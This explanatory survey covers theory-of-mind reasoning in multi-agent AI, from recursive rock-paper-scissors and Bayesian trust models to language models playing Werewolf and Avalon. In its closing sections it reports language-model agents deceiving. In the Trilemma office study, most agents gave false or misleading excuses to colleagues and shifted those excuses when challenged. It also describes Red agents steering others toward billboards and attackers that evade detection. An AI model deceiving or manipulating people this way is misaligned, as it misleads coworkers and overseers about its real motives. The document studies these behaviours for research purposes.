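Caution limits the damage from a wrong prediction, but an agent may also be able to predict others better by working out what they think. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. They may be reasoning about the agent too, so the agent can also consider what others think it thinks, and so on without end. Each further level takes more computation and adds assumptions that may be wrong.

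### Orders of theory of mind

Researchers number the levels of reasoning about others as orders. A zero-order agent predicts another's next action from its past actions, as in fictitious play. A first-order agent predicts the action from the other's goal and beliefs. A second-order agent also considers what the other believes about the agent's own beliefs. For example, suppose both players in rock–paper–scissors have mostly played paper so far. A zero-order player expects paper again and plays scissors. A first-order player expects its opponent to reason this way and play scissors, so it plays rock. A second-order player expects its opponent to play rock for that reason, so it plays paper.

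| Order | Reasoning | Move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They usually play paper | Scissors |
| 1 | They expect my usual paper, so they will play scissors | Rock |
| 2 | They think I expect their usual paper and will play scissors, so they will play rock | Paper |
| 3 | They think I expect scissors and will play rock, so they will play paper | Scissors |

Because the game has only three moves, the third-order player chooses the same move as the zero-order player. A player can also lose by reasoning too far beyond its opponent. Each order gives the best reply to an opponent exactly one order lower, so a second-order player who meets a zero-order player here plays paper against scissors and loses. An agent therefore also has to estimate how deeply its opponent reasons.

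### Why the cost grows with depth

One way to represent beliefs about beliefs is the interactive POMDP, which Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced in 2005. An ordinary POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that can't see the full state of its environment. The agent assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation and plans accordingly. In the interactive version, it assigns a probability to each combination of

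(state of the environment, model of the other agent)

An agent's model of another agent includes that agent's goal and beliefs. An agent of order k considers models of order k − 1, which include beliefs about models of order k − 2, and so on down to order 0, where beliefs are only about the environment.

To predict what the other agent will do, an agent has to work out what the other would do under each candidate model. If it considers ten candidates at every level and can't reuse any of the work, it must solve 10 extra planning problems at order 1, 110 at order 2 and 1,110 at order 3. This is why the amount of computation rises sharply with depth, as Gurney notes in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

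### Competitive games

One hypothesis is that people evolved theory of mind because it helped them outwit rivals. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) tested this in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* by having simulated agents with theory of mind of orders 0 to 4 play four zero-sum games. Three were versions of rock–paper–scissors, which the same two agents played 20 times in a row. The fourth was Limited Bidding, which they played 50 times in a row. In this game, each player has tokens worth 1 to 5 and uses one per round, and the higher token wins the round.

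An agent in these simulations makes predictions at every order of reasoning it can use and combines them according to how well each order has worked. Suppose a first-order agent has seen its opponent play rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. On this record alone, it would play paper. But its first-order reasoning predicts, with a confidence of 0.9, that the opponent will play paper. The agent therefore keeps a tenth of each original probability and adds 90 percentage points to paper. This gives 5% for rock, 93% for paper and 2% for scissors, so it plays scissors. Its confidence rises after a correct prediction and falls after a wrong one, at a rate set by the agent's learning speed.

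First-order agents clearly beat zero-order agents, as did second-order agents against first-order ones. Third-order agents had only a small advantage over second-order agents. In ordinary rock–paper–scissors, a fourth-order agent beat a third-order one only if it learned faster, and in Limited Bidding, fourth-order agents had no advantage.

The third-order agent's advantage was still small in a version with five moves, each of which loses to exactly one other, so the small number of moves was not the main reason. De Weerd and colleagues attribute the small advantage to the second-order opponent's reaction. Once the third-order agent starts to reason at second order, all the opponent's predictions fail. The opponent loses confidence in them and goes back to zero-order play until its predictions start working again. These constant changes make the opponent hard for the third-order agent to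 exploit.

Theory of mind also helped less in a version where each move loses to two others, because a player who expects paper has two equally good replies, which makes that player harder to predict. As in matching pennies, a player gains nothing from any order of reasoning against an opponent who plays at random.

### A cooperative signalling game

Another theory is that people evolved theory of mind in order to cooperate. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij tested this by simulating a sender and a receiver who each have to move a token to a goal on a three-by-three board. Only the sender knows the goals, and it can communicate only through the route its token takes. Each pair played until it had succeeded with all 56 combinations of goals. They averaged the number of failures over 20,000 repetitions, for senders with two different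 habits.

| Sender's order | Receiver's order | Failures if senders prefer short routes | Failures if senders prefer short routes through the receiver's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 771 | 776 |
| 1 | 0 | 221 | 225 |
| 0 | 1 | 49 | 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 139 | 85 |
| 2 | 1 | 52 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 144 | 0 |

Two zero-order agents failed about 14 times per combination, while a receiver who tried the nine squares one by one would fail only four times on average. The agents draw opposite conclusions from a failure. If the receiver wrongly goes to square 6, the sender concludes that the route will send the receiver there in future, while the receiver concludes that the route means any square except 6. A first-order receiver avoids this problem by working out what the sender must now believe. There was a similar difficulty with a partner's beliefs in Cat and Dog, among the language models that each took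 their own convention to be the natural one.

When senders simply preferred short routes, the best pair was a zero-order sender with a first-order receiver. Making the sender first-order too almost tripled the failures, because each agent then wrongly modelled the other as zero-order. Second-order reasoning was most useful when senders liked to pass through the receiver's goal. A second-order sender knew that a first-order receiver would expect this, so it avoided routes that could indicate two different squares, and the pair never failed. This success depended on both agents taking the sender's habit for granted, much like a convention. The simulations did not test orders above 2, but a higher order could not have reduced this pair's failures any further.

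### Negotiation

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij also studied mixed motives, using Colored Trails, a game in which players trade the coloured tokens they need to cross a board of coloured tiles. A trade can benefit both sides, but each wants better terms for itself. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014) simulates a three-player version in which two players make competing offers to the third. First-order reasoning led to better offers. Second-order reasoning helped further because the agent could take its competitor's likely offer into account, but higher orders added less.

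Verbrugge, Verheij and de Weerd (2017), in *Negotiating with other minds*, studied pairs who took turns making offers without knowing each other's preferences. First-order reasoning helped only a little, but second-order reasoning helped greatly. In this game, the other player can also learn something about what an agent wants from its offers, and a second-order agent can choose its offers with that in mind.

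The benefit of theory of mind also depends on how much the environment changes. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) report in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* that agents gained little from theory of mind when the environment was highly predictable. When more of its features changed over time, zero-order agents had trouble predicting others, and agents with theory of mind scored higher.

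### Would evolution favour deeper reasoning?

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, asked which orders would survive natural selection if deeper reasoning had no biological drawback, such as needing a larger brain. Agents of orders 0 to 4 played every possible opponent, for up to 512 rounds, in hide-and-seek and the "battle of the sexes", in which two people prefer different outings but would rather go together than apart. The researchers call the second game cooperative, but it is mixed-motive in the terms used here. They then simulated evolution by letting each order become more common if it scored above the population average.

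In hide-and-seek, the higher-order agent won in every pairing, and eventually only fourth-order agents survived. In the battle of the sexes, the population settled into a mixture of orders 1 and 2. A first-order agent did best of all when its partner reasoned more deeply, perhaps because the partner could predict it well and accommodated it. Two first-order agents failed to coordinate, but two second-order agents succeeded. Usually, one of the second-order agents came to believe its partner was zero-order, while the other believed its partner was first-order. Both were wrong, but because their beliefs differed, they behaved like a well-matched pair.

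The hide-and-seek result seems to conflict with the small gains that de Weerd and colleagues found beyond order 2. Longer matches probably don't fully explain this, since de Weerd and colleagues' rock–paper–scissors results were similar over 100 games. But their agents assumed that an opponent learned as fast as they did, whereas Devaine and colleagues' agents estimated how their opponent learned. The point at which gains stop may therefore depend on how well agents reason at each order, as well as on the game.

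Deeper reasoning had a drawback even in hide-and-seek. A higher-order agent has more unknowns to estimate, so it predicted a much simpler opponent less accurately, and won less from it, than an opponent just below its own level. Theory of mind didn't make agents more cooperative either, since agents of every order defected in the prisoner's dilemma.

In another evolutionary model, two players in the Centipede Game take turns either to end the game or to let it continue. *Evolution of a theory of mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) found that limited reasoning can also flourish in this game if players sometimes make reasoning mistakes.

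### Theory of mind without shared goals

Most of these studies compare games that differ in more than goal alignment. *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) varied alignment and theory of mind separately in the same task. In active inference, an agent updates its beliefs to fit what it senses and acts to bring the world closer to the state it wants.

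Two agents moved around a ring of 60 cells without knowing where they were on it. One had a very reliable sensor and the other a very poor one. Each had a private target, and they also shared one. With theory of mind, the weak agent could use its partner's movements to work out its own position. If the strong agent stopped, for example, it was probably at a target, and the weak agent could see how far away that was. With goal alignment, both agents gave up their private targets. The researchers ran each of the four combinations of theory of mind and goal alignment, with and without each, 180 times.

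| | No theory of mind | Weak agent has theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Private targets kept** | Baseline | The weak agent did better, but the pair as a whole did not |
| **Only the shared target** | The pair did better, but the weak agent was still slow | Both the weak agent and the pair did best |

Theory of mind and alignment complemented each other. A strong agent with two possible targets is a poor guide, because stopping doesn't reveal which one it has reached. Its movements are much easier to interpret when there is a single shared target. Part of the benefit of alignment comes from how Kaufmann and colleagues measured the pair's performance, because their measure favours agents that end up near the shared target. They also warn that too much theory of mind could lead an agent to follow a confident but wrong partner.

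### When is it worth starting?

These simulations fix an agent's maximum order in advance. Gurney's model, from June 2026, is about when an agent in a conflict should use theory of mind at all. One motivation for it was a US defence research programme that built AI coaches for search-and-rescue teams. The teams could do the tasks well without much social interaction, so the coaches' theory of mind was largely redundant.

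The model is a causal diagram with four inputs:

- Complexity covers the number of agents, the stakes and the history of the conflict.
- Information asymmetry is how much the agents' information differs, including information about each other's intentions.
- Tractability is whether an analytical solution exists, such as an equilibrium.
- Sophistication is the agent's ability to reason recursively, recognise what game it is in and model opponents.

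From these inputs and from signals during the conflict, the agent estimates how sophisticated its opponent is and whether it can find the solution itself. It starts to reason about the opponent's mind if

λ₁ · asymmetry + λ₂ · (1 − accessible tractability) + λ₃ · |own sophistication / opponent's estimated sophistication − 1| > threshold

Accessible tractability ranges from 0 to 1 and rises with the agent's ability to derive a solution. The λs are weights. A second test then determines whether the agent accepts the result of its reasoning. Acceptance is more likely if the signals are strong, the agent is sophisticated and the conflict is simple.

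Gurney describes asymmetry as a precondition, because an agent has nothing to infer if everyone has the same information. But the formula adds asymmetry to the other terms. If all the weights and the threshold are 1, an agent with an asymmetry of 0, an accessible tractability of 0.2 and a sophistication ratio of 1.5 gets 0 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 and starts reasoning about others. Multiplying by asymmetry would prevent this. Gurney acknowledges the problem and leaves the choice between adding and multiplying to future tests.

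How easy a game is to solve also doesn't reliably predict whether theory of mind will help. Rock–paper–scissors has a simple solution, playing at random, but de Weerd and colleagues' first-order agents won almost every round against some zero-order opponents.

The model's main outcome is how accurately the agent understands its opponent, but that accuracy may not affect the agent's payoff. For example, the racing mouse with a strong smell to follow should go left whatever its rival believes. The model doesn't include goal alignment as an input, although Gurney expects the same structure to work for cooperation with different weights. The weights and thresholds don't have values yet. Planned simulations would test whether an agent that reasons selectively can understand others as accurately as one using other methods, with fewer rounds of reasoning.

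### Can simple automata do without it?

A more basic objection is that social behaviour may not require theory of mind. John Miller simulated finite state machines, which have a fixed number of states and simple rules for moving between them. Tit-for-tat, for example, needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. When such machines evolve together, they come to cooperate, coordinate and fight. Gurney argues that we must either accept that social behaviour doesn't require theory of mind or attribute theory of mind to these machines.

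Behaviour that looks like theory of mind can have a simpler cause. In some tasks, people respond faster when a figure on the screen shares their point of view, which researchers took as evidence that people automatically adopt the figure's perspective. But replacing the figure with an arrow produces the same effect.

The objection is correct that theory of mind isn't necessary, but an agent may still gain from having it. Devaine and colleagues added two other kinds of agents. Those that repeat whatever has been rewarded survived only when games were very short, and those that always play an equilibrium policy never survived.

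Automata that evolve together have many generations to adapt to each other, but an agent that meets a stranger has to adapt within a few encounters. The zero-order pairs in the signalling game learned to communicate without modelling each other's minds, but only after more than 700 failures.

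## What should an agent do when it does not know the others' goals?

Knowing what other agents think is of little use without some idea of what they want. An agent that doesn't know another agent's goal can treat each possible goal as a hidden type and update the probability of each type as it observes the other's actions. Game theorists call a game with hidden types a Bayesian game, a model the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1967.

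### Good behaviour as weak evidence

Suppose the café hires a bookkeeper who handles only small sums at first. The owner thinks the bookkeeper is probably an ally who wants the café to do well, but could be an opportunist or an adversary. An ally balances the books in 90% of months, because everyone makes mistakes. An opportunist wants access to the main account, and so works exactly as an ally would while the sums are small. An adversary wants to cause trouble and balances the books in only 30% of months.

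| Type | Probability at the start | Chance of a good month | After one good month | After ten good months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 60% | 90% | 64% | 67% |
| Opportunist | 30% | 90% | 32% | 33% |
| Adversary | 10% | 30% | 4% | Almost 0% |

To update after a good month, the owner multiplies each type's probability by that type's chance of a good month, then divides by the sum of these products. The ally's probability becomes 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.84, or 64%. Ten good months practically rule out an adversary. But the ally remains exactly twice as likely as the opportunist after any number of good months, because both are equally likely to produce one.

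### When to stop trusting

The owner now has to decide whether to give the bookkeeper sole access to the main account. This is worth 10 to the café if the bookkeeper is honest and −40 if the bookkeeper steals. Under a guarded policy, the owner approves every payment, which is worth 6 in either case. If h is the probability that the bookkeeper would steal, sole access is worth

10(1 − h) − 40h = 10 − 50h

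This is less than 6 when h exceeds 0.08. More generally, suppose an agent gains c from trusting a friend, loses l from trusting an enemy and gets g from being guarded. It should switch to the guarded policy when h exceeds (c − g)/(c + l).

After ten good months h is still 33%, so the owner should keep approving payments. Instead of learning more, the owner could reduce the possible loss. If insurance cut it from 40 to 1, the threshold would rise to 36%, and sole access would be the better policy even with h at 33%.

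A test with sums worth stealing would be more informative. Suppose an opportunist handling medium sums has a good month only 30% of the time. One good month then reduces h from 33% to 14%, and a second reduces it to 5%, which is below the threshold.

An opportunist who expects a test may still pass it. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses how people whose motives are uncertain become credible by being reliable, and when they benefit from exploiting that reputation. Suppose the bookkeeper can steal only once and has a 90% chance each month of keeping the job. Stealing 40 in nineteen months is then worth 0.9¹⁹ × 40 = 5.4 today, so an opportunist who expects to control the main account by then will not steal a medium sum of 5 now.

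If the sums rise by less than 11% a month, however, the opportunist will steal early, while the sums are still small, because the rise doesn't make up for the risk of losing the job while waiting. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) finds a similar pattern in a model of repeated advice, where only the person receiving the advice knows how far the two sides' interests conflict. If the conflict may be large, the stakes start small and increase over time.

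### The same action, different beliefs

Suppose the bookkeeper, after ten good months, pays an invoice from a firm that doesn't exist. An opportunist might do this to steal, but an ally might do it by mistake. Say an ally who knows the invoice is fake pays it 2% of the time, and any other bookkeeper pays it 90% of the time.

| What the owner assumes about the bookkeeper | Probability of an opportunist after the payment |
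|---|---|
| Didn't know that the invoice was fake | 33% |
| Was equally likely to know or not to know | 49% |
| Knew that the invoice was fake | 96% |

The owner saw the same payment in every row, so what the owner concludes about the bookkeeper's goal depends on what the owner assumes the bookkeeper believed.

Inverse methods, such as inverse reinforcement learning, work backwards from actions to the goals that would explain them. The versions that allow for false beliefs consider every combination of goal and belief:

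P(goal, belief | action) ∝ P(action | goal, belief) · P(goal, belief)

To calculate the first factor, they usually assume that the agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q). Q is how good the action looks given the agent's goal and beliefs, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. In the middle row of the table, this calculation also reduces the probability that the bookkeeper knew about the fake from 50% to 26%, because most people who would knowingly pay it are opportunists.

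Different combinations of goal and belief can predict the same action. A mouse that runs left may want the cheese and believe it is on the left, or want to avoid the cheese and believe it is on the right. An observer who can't tell what the mouse believes has to watch it where it can see the cheese to learn its goal. Similarly, the owner could warn the bookkeeper about a particular fake invoice and see whether the bookkeeper still pays it, though an opportunist who recognises the test will refuse.

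### Finding allies among deceivers

Hidden-role games are built around this problem. In Werewolf, also known as Mafia, a few players secretly belong to a team that eliminates someone every night. Each day, the surviving players talk and vote to eliminate a suspect. One villager, the Seer or Detective, can secretly check other players' roles.

Fritzen, Forney and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios*, point out that a player who claims to be the Detective may not be. A program that has learned to associate confident claims with the role will trust a liar. The liar may even be an ally who wants to draw attention away from the real Detective. Fritzen and colleagues propose a causal diagram that distinguishes actions that change the state of the game, actions that reveal it and actions that misrepresent it. They have not tested it in a game, and the search it requires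 grows exponentially with the number of players and actions.

Claiming to be the Seer can make a player more likely to be the Seer and also more likely to be a Werewolf. Take a game with two Werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four ordinary villagers. To one of these villagers, each other player initially has a 1/7 chance of being the Seer and a 2/7 chance of being a Werewolf. If the Seer claims the role half the time, each Werewolf claims it a quarter of the time and nobody else claims it, both probabilities rise to 1/2 for a player who makes the claim.

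In Avalon, players vote on who goes on a series of quests, and any Evil player on a quest can secretly make it fail. With three Good and two Evil players, an ordinary Good player starts with six pairs of players who could be the Evil ones. If a quest by two other players fails, at least one of them is Evil, which rules out the pair made up of the remaining two and leaves five. If the quest succeeds, all six pairs remain possible, because an Evil player may let early quests succeed to gain trust.

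#### Trained agents

In 2019 the program DeepRole outperformed people at five-player Avalon, both as a team-mate and as an opponent, in online games without chat. It trained by self-play with a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, and used deduction to rule out impossible combinations of roles.

A more recent language-model agent learned skills for different phases of Avalon and converts the history of play into a structured summary. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports that the agent's win rate against GPT-5.4 was about 1% below those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. The paper describes Good as the harder side to play because Evil players know each other from the start, while Good players have to infer roles from proposals, votes and quest results.

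#### Language models without special training

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31,472 eight-player games of Werewolf among models that were leading in February 2026. It estimates each model's skill in each role, since a simple win rate also depends on which roles a model was given. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did best, and both were good at deceiving and at detecting deception. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did poorly as the Seer, perhaps because they couldn't share what they knew without arousing suspicion. GPT-5 mini was weak in every role.

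GPT-5 mini did much better in *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), against mostly smaller models. It was one of the two best models overall across 22 games, six of them with hidden roles. In the Resistance, a game similar to Avalon, it was the best of ten models at playing the loyal side because it kept spies off the teams it proposed, but it was only average as a spy. In most of the hidden-role games, the smallest models were not reliably better than chance at voting for hidden opponents. Half of the ten models also gave away their own side's secret in two word games. The results were mixed when models wrote strategy guides for themselves after practice games.

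Discussion doesn't always help players find their enemies. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes experiments by Huang and Xiao in which language models played Mafia. In groups of 8 to 46, players identified their enemies better when everyone spoke at once than when nobody spoke, but taking turns removed most of this advantage. In groups of 70, players who read eight statements a day did worse than players who read none.

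### A team with an unknown adversary

In a hidden-role game, everyone knows the rules and each role's goal. A team of robots, by contrast, may have a member that has broken down or come under an attacker's control, without knowing which member it is or what it is now trying to do. The usual defence prepares for the worst case, an attacker who wants the team to fail completely. Kazari and Dán (2026) argue in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* that this defence can work poorly against an attacker with a different goal.

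One approach models the situation as a Bayesian game in which a type 0 agent wants the team to succeed, a type 1 agent wants it to fail, and agents of the types in between have other goals. The team looks for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every policy is optimal given the agents' beliefs, and the agents update those beliefs with Bayes' rule wherever possible.

There are infinitely many possible goals, so Kazari and Dán group attackers by the damage they do. First they train a normal cooperative team as a reference. The severity of an attack on this team is

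(normal reward − reward under the attack) / (normal reward − lowest reward any attack can cause)

Suppose the reference team normally earns 100 and the worst attack reduces this to 20. An attack that leaves the team with 70 has a severity of 30/80, or 0.375. If the severity scale is divided into four equal bands, this attack falls in the second, from 0.25 to 0.5.

The training method, called BATPAL, then works as follows:

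1. For each band, it trains an attacker to do as much damage as possible to the current team, while keeping its severity against the reference team within the band.
2. It trains a neural network to estimate, from what each agent has observed, which team member is the attacker, if any, and which band the attack belongs to.
3. It trains the team to choose actions based on these estimates.

The bands help because a team that prepares for the worst attack in a mild band can lose less by being too cautious. Kazari and Dán prove that if agents can observe the full state and the team knows which band it faces, it falls short of the best possible response by at most k/K of the range of rewards, where k is the band's number and K is the number of bands. In the example, the limit is 20 for the mildest of four bands, compared with 80 for a team that prepares only for the worst attack overall.

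The table shows results against two attackers. One tries only to reduce the team's reward, while the other also tries to avoid detection. The team in the last column knows the attack and has trained against it, but none of the other teams had met either attacker in training. Scores are win rates in the StarCraft battles and rescaled rewards in the other tasks.

| Task | Attacker | BATPAL | Best of four other methods | Team that knows the attack |
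|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, 5 agents | Damage only | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Foraging, 5 agents | Avoids detection | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Covering landmarks, 3 agents | Damage only | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Covering landmarks, 3 agents | Avoids detection | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| StarCraft battle, 5 agents | Damage only | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| StarCraft battle, 5 agents | Avoids detection | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.83 |
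| StarCraft battle, 10 agents | Damage only | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| StarCraft battle, 10 agents | Avoids detection | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

BATPAL also did about as well as an ordinary team when there was no attack. Kazari and Dán describe its performance against unseen attacks as almost free of regret. That fits some of the results, but in others the team would have gained a lot from knowing which attack it faced. In the smaller StarCraft battle, another method did better against the mildest attack, winning 84% of the time to BATPAL's 66%.

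Without estimates of the attacker's type, the win rate in that battle against the attacker that only does damage fell from 72% to 33%. Giving the team the true band instead of an estimate raised it only to 34%. Kazari and Dán attribute this to the band describing how severe an attack is, but not what the attacker does. Training against four fixed attackers gave 42%, so variety alone was not enough to reach 72%.

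The bands measure average damage, so an attacker that cooperates until a decisive moment could fall into the same band as one that does a little harm throughout. The method also assumes a single attacker whose goal stays the same for the whole task.

### Advice from strangers

An agent may also have to judge strangers by what they tell it. In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) simulated 150 "Blue" agents trying to reach destinations in New York and 100 "Red" agents trying to persuade them to go past billboards. Blue agents could get useful advice from each other but didn't know who was Red. All the agents ran on a small language model, Qwen3-4B, and the researchers retrained both sides over ten rounds.

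The share of Blue agents who reached their destination rose from 46.0% to a peak of 57.3% in the tenth round. The agents were safest earlier, in the eighth round, when the share who passed a billboard was lowest, though still 70.7%.

Blue agents rejected more than 90% of individual suggestions to go to a billboard, yet 84.6% of those who at first rejected such a suggestion ended up at one. An agent that accepts each bad suggestion with an independent probability of 10% has a 65% chance of accepting at least one of ten. Among Blue agents who met a Red agent once, 56.6% passed a billboard, compared with 94.8% of those who had several such meetings. Red agents' persistence probably explains part of this difference, but agents who wander around for longer will also meet more Red agents and pass more billboards by chance.

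### Colleagues with the same secret

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) studied agents with hidden motives in an ordinary office task. Personal AI agents had to divide two jobs between two data scientists, Alice and Carol. One job required working with Bob, a colleague both women privately refused to work with because he had harassed them. Their agents learned this from private messages they were told not to reveal. Another colleague's agent kept asking for reasons.

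Of 140 agents running on seven open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid the job with Bob. Of these, 107 made false claims or gave a misleading reason, such as being better suited to the other job. Both jobs were properly staffed in 16 of the 70 runs. Stronger confidentiality instructions reduced the share of agents that revealed the preference from 71% to 1%, but agents given such instructions were also more likely to deceive.

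#### Testing an excuse

In a variation, another colleague asked Alice for help at four o'clock, the only time Bob was free to meet. GPT-5.6 Sol refused the job by presenting this appointment as fixed in 8 of 10 runs, and Kimi K3 did so in 2 of 10. The researchers then removed Alice's wish to avoid Bob and changed nothing else in her situation. In 58 of 62 runs across seven models, her agent moved or declined the appointment, and Alice always ended up working with Bob.

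Alice's colleagues could remove the obstacle but not her motive. Someone who really has a scheduling conflict will accept a different time. When Bob offered a later slot, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped mentioning the schedule and called the job "a hard assignment constraint". Other agents sometimes reasoned this way too, concluding that an easily avoided obstacle couldn't be the real one.

#### Guessing the other's motive

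In 62 of 82 runs with the strictest confidentiality instructions, Alice's or Carol's agent considered that the other woman might also be avoiding Bob. The agents usually got this idea from their own employee's secret. They were right, but only because the researchers had given both women the same motive. An agent that reasons this way will misjudge people who differ from its employee.

Bob's agent had less information. In eight of the 38 runs of the main experiment where neither woman's agent had clearly disclosed the problem, it explicitly considered that someone might be avoiding Bob, but it dismissed the idea in six of those eight. In one run, it dropped the idea after finding that Bob's past messages with both women were friendly. This was weak evidence, because people are often polite to colleagues they dislike.

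Taraz and colleagues also searched 88 runs with the model GLM-5.3-Flash for cooperation between the two women's agents. In four runs, the agents stopped competing and left the decision to the manager. The agents cooperated more closely when they considered each other's motives more seriously.

| Run | Did an agent consider that the other woman was avoiding Bob? | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
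| 1 | Yes | Told each other that they had private reasons and agreed to go to the manager together |
| 2 | Yes | The same |
| 3 | Briefly | One offered to go to the manager if the other refused to swap |
| 4 | No | Each separately left the decision to the manager |

In the first run, Alice's agent noted that "Carol might have her own Bob-avoidance" and wrote to her privately instead of pressing her in public. In the third run, Carol's agent couldn't tell whether Alice knew what claiming the better job meant for Carol. As with the fake invoice, the same action suggested different motives depending on what Alice knew.

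Four selected runs with one model can't establish that inferring a motive causes cooperation, and the researchers draw no quantitative conclusions from them. The job with Bob also remained unstaffed in all four runs.

Agents didn't always cooperate even when they were certain of the other's motive. In another set of experiments, Alice and Carol had already told each other that they wouldn't work with Bob. In 105 runs, Alice's agent read those messages and then wrote privately to Carol. Its messages included a cooperative gesture in 74 of these runs, but in 26 they only urged Carol to take the job with Bob. In some of those 26 runs, the agent had acknowledged the shared problem in its reasoning but thought its only duty was to protect its own employee.
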